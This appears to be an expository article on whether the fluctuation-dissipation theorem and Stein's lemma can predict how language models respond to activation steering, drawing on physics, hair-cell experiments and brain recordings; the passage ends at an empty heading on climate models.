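# Can correlations in a language model's unperturbed activations predict its response to steering?

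## What the fluctuation-dissipation theorem says and how it applies to steering

According to the fluctuation-dissipation theorem in statistical physics, the correlations in the random fluctuations of a system in thermal equilibrium determine how it responds to a weak push. A physicist with a long enough recording of the undisturbed system can therefore calculate the response without applying a push.

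A language model computes its next word using long vectors of numbers called activations. Steering pushes the model by adding a chosen vector to those activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. Researchers normally learn what a particular vector does by adding it and observing the model's behaviour. If something like the theorem held for language models, they could predict the effect of every vector from a single recording of ordinary activations.

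The relation between fluctuations and response is exact when the probability distribution of the fluctuations is known. Correlations predicted the response poorly in the only direct comparison on steering so far. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) found that the median effect of a small push was between 2.8 and 4.6 per cent of what a regression on a single feature implied, depending on the model. The study was not designed to test the theorem, and nobody has yet explicitly tested it on steering. The link between the physics and the experiments on language models rests on matching formulas, so the formulas come first.

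### A particle in a fluid

The oldest example is a grain of pollen in water. The grain jiggles because water molecules strike it from all sides and the blows don't quite cancel. If a steady force pulls the grain in one direction, it drifts, and the water resists with a drag proportional to its speed. Einstein (1905) realised that the molecular blows cause both the jiggling and the drag, so the size of one must determine the size of the other.

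An equation that Paul Langevin introduced a few years later makes this quantitative. Let the grain have mass $m$, velocity $V$ and drag coefficient $\alpha$:

$$m\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -\alpha V + \text{random force}.$$

With no pull, the velocity's correlation with its own earlier value dies away as $\langle V(t)V(0)\rangle = (k_BT/m)\,e^{-\alpha t/m}$, where $T$ is the temperature, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and the angle brackets stand for an average. The area under that curve is the diffusion coefficient $D = k_BT/\alpha$, which measures how fast the grain wanders. With a pull $F$, the grain settles at the speed where drag balances the pull, $F/\alpha$. Its speed per unit of force, the mobility $\mu$, is therefore $1/\alpha$, and

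$$\mu = \frac{D}{k_BT}.$$

The left side of the equation is a response, and the right side is a property of a grain that nobody is pulling. Marini Bettolo Marconi, Puglisi and colleagues (2008), in *Fluctuation-Dissipation*, count this as the first fluctuation-dissipation relation. Because $D$ depends on Avogadro's number, Jean Perrin could count molecules by watching grains wander. His measurements convinced even Wilhelm Ostwald, who had resisted the idea that atoms exist.

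In 1928, Harry Nyquist gave a similar explanation for the voltage noise across a resistor, with electrical resistance in place of drag. Callen and Welton (1951) proved the general theorem. Ryogo Kubo, who reviewed the subject in 1966, extended it to pushes that vary over time.

### The static form and the time-dependent form

The simplest version involves no time at all. A system in equilibrium occupies a state $x$ with the Boltzmann probability $p_0(x) \propto e^{-H_0(x)/k_BT}$, where $H_0(x)$ is the energy of the state. Switch on a weak field of strength $\varepsilon$ that lowers each state's energy in proportion to some quantity $A(x)$, so that the energy becomes $H_0 - \varepsilon A$. For a magnet, $\varepsilon$ would be the magnetic field and $A$ the magnetisation. The new distribution is the old one times $e^{\varepsilon A/k_BT}$, rescaled so that the probabilities still sum to one.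 Statisticians call this operation tilting. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$p_\varepsilon(x) \approx p_0(x)\left[1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{k_BT}\big(A(x) - \langle A\rangle\big)\right].$$

Multiply by any other quantity $B(x)$, sum over the states, and the change in the average of $B$ comes out as

$$\Delta\langle B\rangle \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{k_BT}\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The change per unit of field, called the susceptibility, is the covariance of $A$ and $B$ in the undisturbed system divided by the temperature. If $A$ and $B$ tend to rise and fall together when left alone, a field that favours $A$ also raises $B$. A similar formula gives a body's heat capacity $C_V$ as the variance of its energy divided by $k_BT^2$.

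This derivation needs only a probability distribution and a small tilt, so the same identity holds if someone tilts a language model's distribution over next words. Temperature then affects only the units.

The time-dependent form concerns a brief push at time 0 and a measurement at a later time $t$. In Kubo's theory the response is

$$R(t) = -\frac{1}{k_BT}\,\frac{d}{dt}\langle B(t)A(0)\rangle .$$

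A push of varying strength can be treated as a series of brief pushes whose effects add up to first order. If a constant field stays on indefinitely, the sum of all the $R(t)$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)/k_BT$, provided the correlations die out. This is the static form of the theorem. Lars Onsager had earlier guessed the physical content, that a system relaxes after a small push in the same way as after a spontaneous fluctuation. Sarracino and Vulpiani (2019) point out in *On the Fluctuation-Dissipation Relation in non-equilibrium and non-Hamiltonian systems* that the classical derivation relies on detailed balance, the equilibrium condition that every transition happens as often as its reverse.

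### The generalised relation

A generalised fluctuation-response relation holds for systems that do not obey detailed balance, such as the atmosphere or a box of shaken sand. *Generalized Fluctuation-Dissipation relations holding in non-equilibrium dynamics* (2021) credits it to Agarwal (1972) and, independently, to Vulpiani and colleagues. The derivation in Marini Bettolo Marconi and colleagues is short, and steering a language model leads to the same calculation.

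Suppose the system is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time, and let $\rho(x)$ be the probability density of its full state $x$. Imagine many copies of the system. At time 0, shift every copy by the same small vector $\delta$. The density is now $\rho(x-\delta)$: the same shape, moved over. After that the copies evolve by their usual rules, whatever those are. The average of $B$ at time $t$ can differ from its usual value only because the starting points now carry different weights, so

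$$\Delta\langle B(t)\rangle = \left\langle B(x(t))\;\frac{\rho(x(0)-\delta)-\rho(x(0))}{\rho(x(0))}\right\rangle .$$

This is exact for a shift of any size, as long as $\rho$ is nowhere zero. If $\rho$ is also smooth and the shift is small, then

$$\Delta\langle B(t)\rangle \approx -\sum_j \delta_j\left\langle B(x(t))\,\frac{\partial \ln\rho}{\partial x_j}\Big|_{x(0)}\right\rangle .$$

The gradient of a log density is called a score, in this case the score with respect to the state. The response is still a correlation in the undisturbed system, but it is the correlation of $B$ with the score, and in general the pushed variable itself is no substitute. In equilibrium $\ln\rho$ is minus the energy over $k_BT$, and the classical theorem comes back. If $\rho$ is Gaussian, the score is a linear function of the state and the whole table of responses becomes

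$$R(t) = C(t)\,C(0)^{-1},$$

where $C(t)$ holds the covariance of every variable with every variable a time $t$ earlier, and $C(0)$ is the ordinary covariance matrix.

Nico van Kampen argued in 1971 that linear response theory should not work as well as it does. In a chaotic system, neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially fast, so a linear approximation to a trajectory fails almost at once. By his reasoning, the theory should hold for the electrons in a conductor over one second only if the electric field stays below $10^{-20}$ volts per metre, yet conductors behave linearly at vastly stronger fields. His objection does not apply to the derivation above, which approximates the starting density rather than individual trajectories, because an average over many trajectories is far smoother than any one of them. Chaos still makes the response hard to measure directly. If it is measured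 by perturbing $M$ copies of a chaotic system, the error grows exponentially with time and shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{M}$. The same caution applies to language models, since a push can change one early word and make a single continuation completely different, even where the average over many continuations barely moves.

### Steering and ablation

Current language models use a network design called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and position. Attention, a component of each layer, carries information from earlier positions to later ones. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into probabilities for the next token.

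A steering vector usually comes from comparing activations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes recording activations at the final token of each prompt in two contrasting sets, averaging each set and subtracting one average from the other. Researchers have used such vectors to influence refusal, personality, factuality and expressions of uncertainty. In the typical set-up of *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the steering vector $v$ is a difference of averages at layer 40, scaled to length one. The experimenters added $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at that layer, at every token position, while the model wrote its answer. $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the steering. Decoding was greedy, meaning the model always took its most probable token, so any difference between steered and unsteered runs came from $\alpha$.

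In an ablation, the experimenter sets a component or feature to zero, or to its average value, and sees what changes. The features often come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that decomposes activations into many directions, each rarely active. Steering applies the same edit to every prompt, whereas an ablation subtracts more where the feature was more active and nothing where it was inactive. Guo and colleagues cover both with one expression. If $\Delta(h)$ is the edit to the activation $h$, and $f(h)$ is the output of interest, the first-order effect is the average of $\Delta(h)\cdot\nabla f(h)$.

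### What counts as a fluctuation

A pollen grain jiggles by itself, but a forward pass (one run of the network over a text) is deterministic, so the same text always produces the same activations. We therefore have to specify what varies before we can talk about a model's fluctuations.

The usual source of variation is the prompt. Activations differ across prompts drawn from a collection, with a probability density $p(h)$ that depends on the collection and that nobody can write down. One can also hold the prompt fixed and let the model sample its tokens. The distribution over tokens is then known exactly, because the model computes the probabilities for each token before sampling it. A third source is noise injected into the activations, whose distribution the experimenter chooses. Finally, the weights can vary, if one treats the trained network as one draw from a distribution over networks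 that fit the training data about equally well.

These choices differ in what they measure. Variation over prompts reflects differences between texts, such as a legal contract and a recipe. Those differences may reveal little about what happens when a contract's activation moves slightly in a direction in which contracts' activations never vary. Injecting noise lets the experimenter study small changes around a single activation in any direction, but the model is then no longer unperturbed, because the noise is itself a large number of small random pushes.

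Time in the theorem can also correspond to depth in the language model, where we steer at one layer and measure at a later one, or to token position, where we steer at one token and measure at a later one.

### Steering as a displacement

Take variation over prompts, and let $h$ be the activation at the layer where the push enters. Let $f(h)$ be something measurable further on, such as the log probability of a particular answer. Steering replaces $h$ with $h+d$. For a small $d$ the output changes by roughly $d\cdot\nabla f(h)$ on each prompt, an expansion that *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) also writes down, as motivation only, for the effect of steering one feature on another. Averaging over prompts gives $d$ times the mean gradient. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from $f$ to the density, provided that $f(h)\,p(h)$ vanishes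 far away:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(h+d)]-\mathbb{E}[f(h)] \;\approx\; d\cdot\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(h)] \;=\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\;d\cdot\nabla\log p(h)\big].$$

The right-hand side is a correlation between the output and the score of $p$ with respect to the activation, and it contains no derivative of the model. The identity is the generalised fluctuation-response relation with a later layer in place of a later time. Guo and colleagues state it as a lemma and trace it to Stein (1981) and Stoker (1986), in statistics and econometrics. They don't connect it to physics, but the derivation there is the same. An ablation needs one more term because its edit $\Delta$ changes with $h$. The score term $d\cdot\nabla\log p$ becomes $\nabla\cdot\Delta + \Delta\cdot\nabla\log p$, which matches what Marini Bettolo Marconi and colleagues derive for a force that depends on the state.

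If the activations are Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula reduces to

$$d^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,f).$$

This is Stein's lemma. The vector $\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(h,f)$ contains the coefficients from an ordinary least-squares regression of $f$ on all the coordinates of $h$. A regression that predicts an output from activations in this way is called a linear probe. So if the activations are Gaussian, a linear probe that uses every coordinate correctly predicts the average effect of a small steering vector, no matter how nonlinear $f$ is.

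Real activations may not be Gaussian, in which case the regression slope and the mean gradient can differ. In a one-dimensional example from Guo and colleagues, $h$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability and $f(h)=h^3$. The regression line has slope 1, but the mean gradient is 3 because the derivative of $f$ is 3 at both points. In milder cases the error can be small. Baldovin, Cecconi and Vulpiani (2020), in *Understanding causation via correlations and linear response theory*, simulated three coupled particles and gradually deformed the potential that confined them. The Gaussian formula still gave a usable estimate of the response when the distribution was far from Gaussian. They explain that $C(t)\,C(0)^{-1}$ is always the best linear predictor of the later state from the earlier one, even where it isn't the exact response.

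The static form gives the response as a plain covariance, while the steering formula contains the inverse of a covariance matrix. Both are correct because they describe different kinds of push. A force $g$ tilts the distribution by $e^{g\cdot h}$ (with temperature set to one), and all the coordinates settle into the new distribution together, including those on which no force acts directly. The mean of $h$ moves by $\Sigma g$ and the mean of $f$ moves by $g\cdot\mathrm{Cov}(h,f)$. A displacement $d$ moves $h$ by exactly $d$ and leaves the other directions unchanged. For a Gaussian, the force $g$ has the same effect as the displacement $d=\Sigma g$, so substituting one for the other in either formula gives the other formula.

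Adding a vector to an activation is a displacement, so the inverse belongs in the formula. The calculation is more complicated when the experimenter adds the vector again at every token and the model's output becomes its next input. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) likens the steering strength in such a loop to the strength of a constant applied field. The comparison is fair because a displacement at every step acts like a steady forcing term in an equation of motion. The total effect is then the sum of the responses to the separate displacements. For a particle that diffuses in a bowl-shaped potential at equilibrium, this sum equals the covariance divided by the temperature, and the inverse disappears. Without detailed balance, the sum may not simplify this way, and one has to add up the displacement responses.

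### Two correlated coordinates

A small example shows how much the inverse matters. Suppose an activation has two Gaussian coordinates, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each with variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the output is $f = 2h_1$. Raising $h_1$ by one unit raises $f$ by 2, while changing $h_2$ does not affect $f$.

An observer who has only recordings sees that $\mathrm{Cov}(h_1,f)=2$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(h_2,f)=0.8\times 2=1.6$. With the full covariance matrix,

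$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,f)=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both predictions are right. An observer who regresses $f$ on $h_2$ alone gets a slope of 1.6.

| Displacement by one unit | True change in $f$ | Prediction from the full covariance matrix | Prediction from that coordinate alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
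| along $h_1$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| along $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

The 1.6 is the correct rise in $f$ for a unit force on $h_2$, which would also raise $h_1$ by 0.8 on average. It is wrong for steering, which moves $h_2$ and leaves $h_1$ unchanged. The regressions in the steering comparison by Guo and colleagues use one feature direction at a time, so their poor results are evidence against this shortcut but do not test the formula with the full score.

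The correct answer also depends on the recordings where $h_1$ and $h_2$ differ. Their difference, scaled to unit length, has a variance of 0.2. If their correlation were 0.99, that variance would be 0.01, and inverting the matrix would multiply any estimation error along that direction by 100. Guo and colleagues give an example in which the two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second. The matrix then has no inverse, and a regression on the first coordinate predicts that pushing it has an effect of 1, when the true effect is 0.

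### Conditions for a prediction without a push

Whether correlations can stand in for an experiment depends on five conditions.

The push must be weak. Baldovin and colleagues advise a push that is small compared with the typical values of the variable but large enough to measure its effect above the noise, and they used 0.01 in systems with noise of order one. Steering often uses much larger pushes. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* kept its pushes near or below 13 per cent of the residual stream's average length, which the paper calls moderate, and it cites earlier work in which the added vector was nearly ten times as long as the residual stream. Length is also a poor measure of whether a push is weak. In Qwen2.5-7B, a push of 1 per cent was the largest that kept accuracy on a multiplication task within five points. The exact formula for a finite shift suggests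 that it is better to compare the push with the natural spread of the activations along the pushed direction. Once the shift is comparable to that spread, $p(h-d)$ no longer resembles $p(h)$ and the first-order expansion of the density fails.

The next condition is stationarity, meaning that the recording must follow the same probability distribution as the system at the moment of the push. According to *Fluctuation-Response Relations* (2015), a set of online notes, many proofs of the classical theorem rely on equilibrium only because it is a stationary process, which suggests that stationary systems out of equilibrium should have relations of their own. *Formal Fluctuation-Response Relations for Non-Stationary Systems* (2026) rederives the standard relation for any stationary state and then extends it to systems whose statistics drift. In a language model, pooling activations over token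 positions can violate stationarity, since the start of a text may have different statistics from the middle. Stationarity cannot hold across layers, because every layer computes a different function. A single push at a fixed layer and position requires only that the recorded prompts come from the same population as the steered prompts.

There must also be enough natural variation along the pushed direction. Take two prompts with different activations and a direction $v$ at right angles to the difference between them. Adding any slope along $v$ to the function $f$ can leave its value on both prompts unchanged, so the two observations are compatible with a push along $v$ having any effect. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if the average edit leaves the span of the observed differences and nothing else restricts the shape of $f$, no statistic of the recorded activations and outputs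 determines the size or even the sign of the effect. The same problem arises in chaotic systems that lose energy, which settle onto a thin set of states. The fluctuation-dissipation relation then covers pushes along that set, but pushes off it need a separate calculation unless a little noise smooths the probability density, as Sarracino and Vulpiani expect it to do in practice.

The recording must also contain all the relevant variables. Baldovin and colleagues built a system in which $x$ drives both $y$ and $z$, while $y$ has no influence on $z$. The two driven variables are correlated, yet pushing $y$ leaves $z$ unchanged, and the formula correctly predicts this when it includes all three variables. When they added weak feedback from $y$ to $x$ and applied the formula to $y$ and $z$ alone, the prediction bore no resemblance to the true response. Adding past values of $y$ and $z$ to compensate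 for the missing $x$ made the estimate worse in their example. In a language model, the corresponding variables are the activations at every position that later computation can reach, which is why Guo and colleagues define $h$ over all positions after the first.

Finally, applying the theorem requires either equilibrium or knowledge of the stationary density $\rho$. In equilibrium, the Boltzmann distribution gives the score. Out of equilibrium, the score has to be computed from $\rho$ itself. *Modified fluctuation-dissipation and Einstein relation at non-equilibrium steady states* (2012) notes that Agarwal's form of the relation requires detailed knowledge of $\rho$, and *Generalized Fluctuation-Dissipation relations holding in non-equilibrium dynamics* adds that $\rho$ is in general unknown without detailed balance. Climate researchers have had to estimate it from data. For activations over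 a collection of prompts, we would have to estimate a density in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the obvious simplification is to assume it is Gaussian.

The generalised relation does not assume detailed balance, the equilibrium property that every transition is as frequent as its reverse. The classical formula does, and nothing in a language model's left-to-right writing produces that balance, so there is no reason to expect the classical formula to hold. Sarracino and Vulpiani illustrate the difference with a heavy particle among shaken grains that lose energy whenever they collide. In simulations of a dense gas of such grains, the particle's response to a kick did not follow the correlation of its velocity with its own past, as the equilibrium formula predicts. Adding the correlation with the average velocity of the surrounding grains, weighted by the inverse covariance matrix,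 recovered the measured response. *Out-of-equilibrium generalized fluctuation-dissipation relations* (2012) reaches the same result for a linear model of this kind, in which the relation holds but appears to fail if the hidden variable is left out.

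## Living tissue: a hair cell of the inner ear and recordings of the brain

Living cells burn fuel, so they are not in equilibrium and the classical theorem need not hold in them. Biologists have tested it in cells because a failure can reveal what a cell is doing. In the cleanest test, one group measured both the fluctuations and the response of the same hair cell from the inner ear. Studies of the brain are closer to steering, since they relate a large network's activity at rest to its response. In most of them, however, the response is simulated with a model rather than measured after a real stimulus.

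### Free and driven motion of a hair bundle

Hair cells turn vibration into electrical signals. Each has a tuft of fine protrusions, called a hair bundle, that sound deflects. Many ears also emit faint tones in a quiet room, so something inside them must be doing work. In frogs and reptiles the best candidate was the hair bundle, which can oscillate without any stimulus. The size of the oscillations did not show whether the cell was powering them, because a bundle's stiffness can drop to zero over small displacements, and ordinary thermal collisions might then move it a long way.

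Martin, Hudspeth and Jülicher (2001), in *Comparison of a hair bundle's spontaneous oscillations with its response*, used the fluctuation-dissipation theorem to answer the question. They attached a flexible glass fibre to the top of a bundle from a bullfrog's ear and tracked the fibre's tip to within about a nanometre. They held the base of the fibre still to record the bundle's free motion. The bundle they used as their main example swung back and forth about eight times a second, with a typical displacement of 28 nanometres, and lost its rhythm within about one cycle. They then recorded the driven motion by moving the base back and forth by 15 nanometres, which was small enough to keep the response proportional to the push, for fifty cycles at each of a series of frequencies. They took the recordings of free motion during the two-second rests between these stimuli, so both measurements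 describe the same bundle in the same condition.

The theorem can be written separately for each frequency. Let $\tilde C(\omega)$ be the strength of the free motion at angular frequency $\omega$. Let $\tilde\chi''(\omega)$ be the part of the response that is a quarter of a cycle out of step with the force, which determines how much work the force does on the bundle. At equilibrium,

$$\tilde C(\omega)=\frac{2k_BT}{\omega}\,\tilde\chi''(\omega).$$

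Martin and colleagues had measured both $\tilde C$ and $\tilde\chi''$, so they could ask what temperature would make the equation true. They called the answer the effective temperature:

$$\frac{T_{\text{eff}}(\omega)}{T}=\frac{\omega\,\tilde C(\omega)}{2k_BT\,\tilde\chi''(\omega)}.$$

This ratio is 1 at every frequency for a passive object, but for the oscillating bundle it differed from 1 at every measured frequency and was about 4 at the highest ones. Near 8 hertz, the bundle's own frequency, the ratio diverged and changed sign, because $\tilde\chi''$ passed through zero just where the free motion was strongest. Below that frequency $\tilde\chi''$ was negative, which means that on average the bundle did work on the fibre driving it. A second bundle, which showed no marked oscillation, had a ratio close to 1 throughout, so the violation was not an artefact of the apparatus.

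Energy consumption breaks the theorem because fluctuation and response no longer share a single cause, as they did for the pollen grain, where molecular collisions produced both. In a hair bundle, molecular motors add forces that shake the bundle and, because they depend on its position, also change how it reacts to a push. In the model that Martin and colleagues fitted, the noise in the passive bundle was 2 per cent as strong as in the oscillating one, while the oscillating bundle yielded almost ten times as easily to a force. The second law of thermodynamics forbids a passive object from delivering energy, on average, to whatever is pushing it, but a cell with a fuel supply can do so. *Quantifying entropy production in active fluctuations of the hair-cell bundle* (2018) uses the sounds that lizards' ears emit to estimate the energy output of a single bundle at roughly $10\,k_BT$ per cycle.

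Using the equilibrium formula to predict the response from the free motion would have given even the wrong sign at low frequencies. This failure was the experimenters' result, because it proved that the cell powers the movement, and they did not need to know the mechanism to show this.

### Choosing a variable that restores the relation

Prost, Joanny and Parrondo showed in 2009 that a relation between fluctuation and response still holds far from equilibrium if one correlates a different quantity. Their theorem applies to any steady-state system that is Markovian, meaning that its future depends only on its present state. Dinis, Martin and colleagues applied the theorem to hair-bundle data in *Fluctuation-response theorem for the active noisy oscillator of the hair-cell bundle* (2014).

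At equilibrium, the quantity that belongs with a force on the bundle is the bundle's position $x$. The replacement, $X$, is the score with respect to the force: the rate at which the log probability of the current state changes as one turns up a constant force. Dinis and colleagues described the bundle by two variables, its position $x$ and a variable $y$ related to the internal force from the motors. For a linear system with Gaussian noise, the new variables are

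$$\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\end{pmatrix}=(A^{-1})^{\top}\,C(0)^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix},$$

where $C(0)$ is the covariance matrix of $x$ and $y$, and $A$ describes how they relax and influence each other. The matrix $A^{-1}$ converts a constant force into the displacement that it eventually produces. The rest is the inverse covariance that also appears in the formula for steering.

Nobody can record $y$ directly, so Dinis and colleagues reconstructed it from the position $x$ in two ways. They smoothed the bundle's velocity to remove fast noise, and they calculated the most probable path of $y$ given the recorded path of $x$. A third method derived the missing correlations from the equations of motion without reconstructing $y$. With the smoothed velocity, the ratio of fluctuation to response stayed between 0.5 and 2, whereas the ratio for $x$ alone had diverged and changed sign. In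 simulations, limited averaging produced errors of about 25 per cent even when the true $y$ was known, which suggests that the data did not allow a ratio much closer to 1.

This is weaker evidence than the 2001 experiment, which measured both quantities. Dinis and colleagues took the response in the new variables from a two-variable model whose parameters they had fitted to the free and driven motion together. The data are consistent with the restored relation, but nobody had predicted the driven motion from the free motion alone. *Violation of generalized fluctuation theorems in adaptively driven steady states* (2020) reports that generalised relations can also fail when the driving adapts, and applies the argument to hair cells.

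### The resting brain and the response to a face

Neuroscientists have long wondered whether activity at rest and activity during a task are two aspects of the same thing. *Why should cognitive neuroscientists study the brain's resting state?* uses the theorem to express the hope that one could, in principle, learn the brain's response to a stimulus from suitable correlations at rest, without applying the stimulus. It adds that the resting brain is not in equilibrium, which the classical theorem requires.

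One reason is that influence between neurons often runs one way. *Fluctuation-learning relationship in neural networks* (Kurikawa and Kaneko, 2024) analyses a model network in which every connection is equally strong in both directions. The network's response to a weak input is proportional to the covariance matrix of its spontaneous activity times the input, divided by the strength of the noise. This is the static form of the classical theorem. When connections are not symmetric, the covariance alone is not enough to predict the response.

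Sarracino, Arviv and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting brain evoked response to external stimuli from temporal correlations*, compared a predicted brain response with the measured response to a real stimulus. They recorded seven healthy people with 248 magnetic sensors around the head, both at rest and while pictures of faces appeared on a screen. They summed the absolute values of the signals from all the sensors to measure total activity, and analysed about four minutes of resting data per person.

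The prediction came from the Wilson–Cowan model, which reduces the brain to one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons. Near its resting point, two quantities describe the model: the total activity and the imbalance between the two populations. A fluctuation in the imbalance later changes the total activity, but not the other way round, and this one-way influence breaks detailed balance. Sarracino and colleagues used a linear version of the model with Gaussian noise, so its response is $C(t)\,C(0)^{-1}$, the Gaussian case of the generalised relation.

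In the resting recordings, the correlation of total activity with its own past decayed in two stages, with time constants of $8.8\pm1.5$ and $515\pm200$ milliseconds. In the model, the slow stage comes from the imbalance. A push to the total activity leaves the imbalance unchanged, so the response should lack the slow stage. In the algebra, the cross-correlation between total activity and the imbalance exactly cancels the slow term, leaving a single exponential decay with a time constant of 8.8 milliseconds.

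The measured response did decay as a single exponential. When Sarracino and colleagues allowed a second exponential in the fit, its weight came out close to zero. But the time constant was $55\pm25$ milliseconds, about six times the prediction. They suggest that the stimulus may explain the difference, because the theory assumes a weak, instantaneous push, whereas each face stayed on the screen for a second and the brain's response took time to build up. They also could not see a correlation across the seven people between the decay at rest and the decay after a face. They did not test the size of the response, since they rescaled every measured response to a height of 1.

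The experiment also cannot show that the generalised relation did better than the classical one, because both formulas predict nearly the same shape as the single exponential. The classical formula depends on the slope of the correlation curve, not its height, and the slow stage is almost flat. The slow stage has a weight of about 0.2 in the fitted curve, but under the classical formula it would contribute less than half a per cent of the initial response.

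### An exact relation for model neurons

If the rules governing a single neuron are known, a fitted approximation is unnecessary. Lindner (2022), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for spiking neurons*, studied the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard model. Its voltage drifts towards a fixed level while noise makes it fluctuate. When the voltage reaches a threshold $v_T$, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage drops to a reset value $v_R$. Theorists already had formulas for the spectrum of the spontaneous spikes and for the response of the firing rate to a weak signal, but no simple way to get one from the other.

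Lindner wrote the reset into the voltage equation as a downward kick at each spike, multiplied the equation by the spike train at an earlier time, and averaged. This leaves one awkward term, the correlation between the spikes and the input noise. Gaussian noise can be treated as the sum of a great many independent pieces, each so weak that it acts as a small signal on top of the others. The correlation between spikes and noise is therefore the response to a weak signal, multiplied by the strength of the noise. In suitable units of time and voltage, the result is

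$$2D\,\chi=(1+i\omega)\,S_{xv}+(v_T-v_R)\,S_{xx}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the susceptibility of the firing rate at angular frequency $\omega$, and $D$ is the strength of the noise. $S_{xx}$ is the spectrum of the spikes, and $S_{xv}$ measures how spikes and voltage vary together at each frequency. Predicting the response requires a recording of the voltage as well as the spikes, even though other neurons receive only the spikes.

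Lindner tested the equation on simulated fluctuations and responses. Its two sides agreed over 10,000 runs, and a corresponding relation held for a more realistic neuron that becomes less responsive as it fires and receives noise that is correlated over time. In one test of this neuron, spontaneous activity gave a less noisy estimate of the response than stimulation did at low frequencies, but stimulation was better at high frequencies, so using an exact relation does not always reduce the amount of data needed.

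To apply the theory to a real neuron, an experimenter would need to record the voltage and know the spectrum of the input noise. For the more realistic model, they would also need the nonlinear rule for how the voltage drifts while it is below the threshold, which Lindner expects to be hard to obtain in neurons that adapt. *Fluctuation-response relations and response-response relations for membrane voltage and spike train* (2025) extends the theory to the response of the voltage, again for integrate-and-fire neurons.

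### Measuring brain states by the size of the violation

Researchers have also used the theorem's failure to study the whole brain, much as Martin and colleagues used it to study a hair cell. Deco, Lynn and colleagues fitted a whole-brain model to human neuroimaging data and derived formulas for the size of the violation in *Violations of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem reveal distinct non-equilibrium dynamics of brain states* (2023). They used the size of the violation to compare states such as wakefulness and deep sleep, and they attribute the departure from equilibrium to asymmetric interactions between brain regions. *Fluctuation-dissipation of the Kuramoto model on fruit-fly connectomes* (2025) reports that earlier work found significant violations in wakefulness and a major decrease in deep sleep. *Fluctuation-dissipation theorem and the discovery of distinctive off-equilibrium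 signatures of brain states* (2025) makes the same comparison using a whole-brain model and a version of the theorem for systems out of equilibrium.

Deco and colleagues calculated the response within their fitted model and did not stimulate a brain to check it. A model fitted to resting activity may reproduce every correlation in the recording and still wrongly predict the response to a perturbation that never occurs at rest. The calculated violation would then also be wrong, and only a real stimulus could reveal the error, because the model would fit the recording just as well.

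In *Thermodynamics of consciousness*, Berjaga-Buisan, Monti and colleagues (2026) calculated violations from linear models fitted to spontaneous activity and compared them with a measure from real stimulation, the perturbational complexity index. The index measures how hard it is to compress the pattern of activity that follows a magnetic pulse to the head or, in mice, an electrical pulse to the cortex. It is usually high in conscious subjects and low in unconscious ones.

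| Subjects | Rank correlation between violation and complexity | The same, predicting subjects left out of the fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 mice at three depths of anaesthesia | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 15 people, awake and anaesthetised | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 17 patients with disorders of consciousness | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The people who received ketamine did not respond to anything, but they reported vivid dreams afterwards. Their violations and complexity scores stayed as high as in wakefulness, while both measures fell under xenon and propofol. The violation therefore does not simply track whether someone can respond. However, only five people received each drug.

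Berjaga-Buisan and colleagues computed the violation from a linear model with Gaussian noise, for which $C(t)\,C(0)^{-1}$ gives the response exactly. The model's spontaneous activity therefore determines its response even when the equilibrium formula fails. They take a strong violation to mean that the brain's output cannot be inferred from its intrinsic activity, but their method suggests only that the equilibrium formula fails. They also showed that a number calculated from resting activity rises and falls with the complexity of the real response to a pulse. This is useful for diagnosis, but it does not predict in detail what each pulse will do.

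A violation of the generalised relation means something else. Geli, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *FDTest*, use it to detect missing variables. They apply a constant push until the system settles, record its probability density $P_\varepsilon$, then switch the push off and watch the system return to its usual density $P_0$. From the two densities they define

$$Z=\frac{P_\varepsilon}{P_0}-1.$$

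If the recorded variables contain everything that matters for the future, the average of $Z$ after the switch-off equals the correlation of $Z$ with its own past in the undisturbed system. This holds for pushes of any size, whether or not the system is in equilibrium. In a simulated oscillator with two variables, the difference between the two quantities shrank towards zero as Geli and colleagues added more runs. When they hid one of the variables, the difference levelled off above zero, and more runs did not remove it.

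They then applied the test to one region at a time in models of 90 brain regions, fitted to scans of 15 people awake and 15 in deep sleep. All the pushes were simulated. Violations were larger in regions that received stronger input from the rest of the network, and larger in wakefulness than in deep sleep. Geli and colleagues do not discuss language models, but by the same mathematics, if the correlations among a few features of a language model fail to predict the effect of steering, the size of the error may partly reflect how much the omitted activations matter. The error could equally come from a poor estimate of the density.

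Geli and colleagues' relation is exact for any push, but they chose one that moved the average by about one standard deviation of the spontaneous fluctuations. With much larger pushes, the two densities hardly overlap, and one cannot estimate the correlation from a finite recording. They see two main obstacles to a test on real brains. Experimenters can usually apply only tens or a few hundred pulses, and the data needed to estimate a density grow rapidly with the number of variables. In a language model, an experimenter can repeat the same push on as many prompts as the computing budget allows, but the density is still hard to estimate.

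## Climate models: predicting forced change from natural variability

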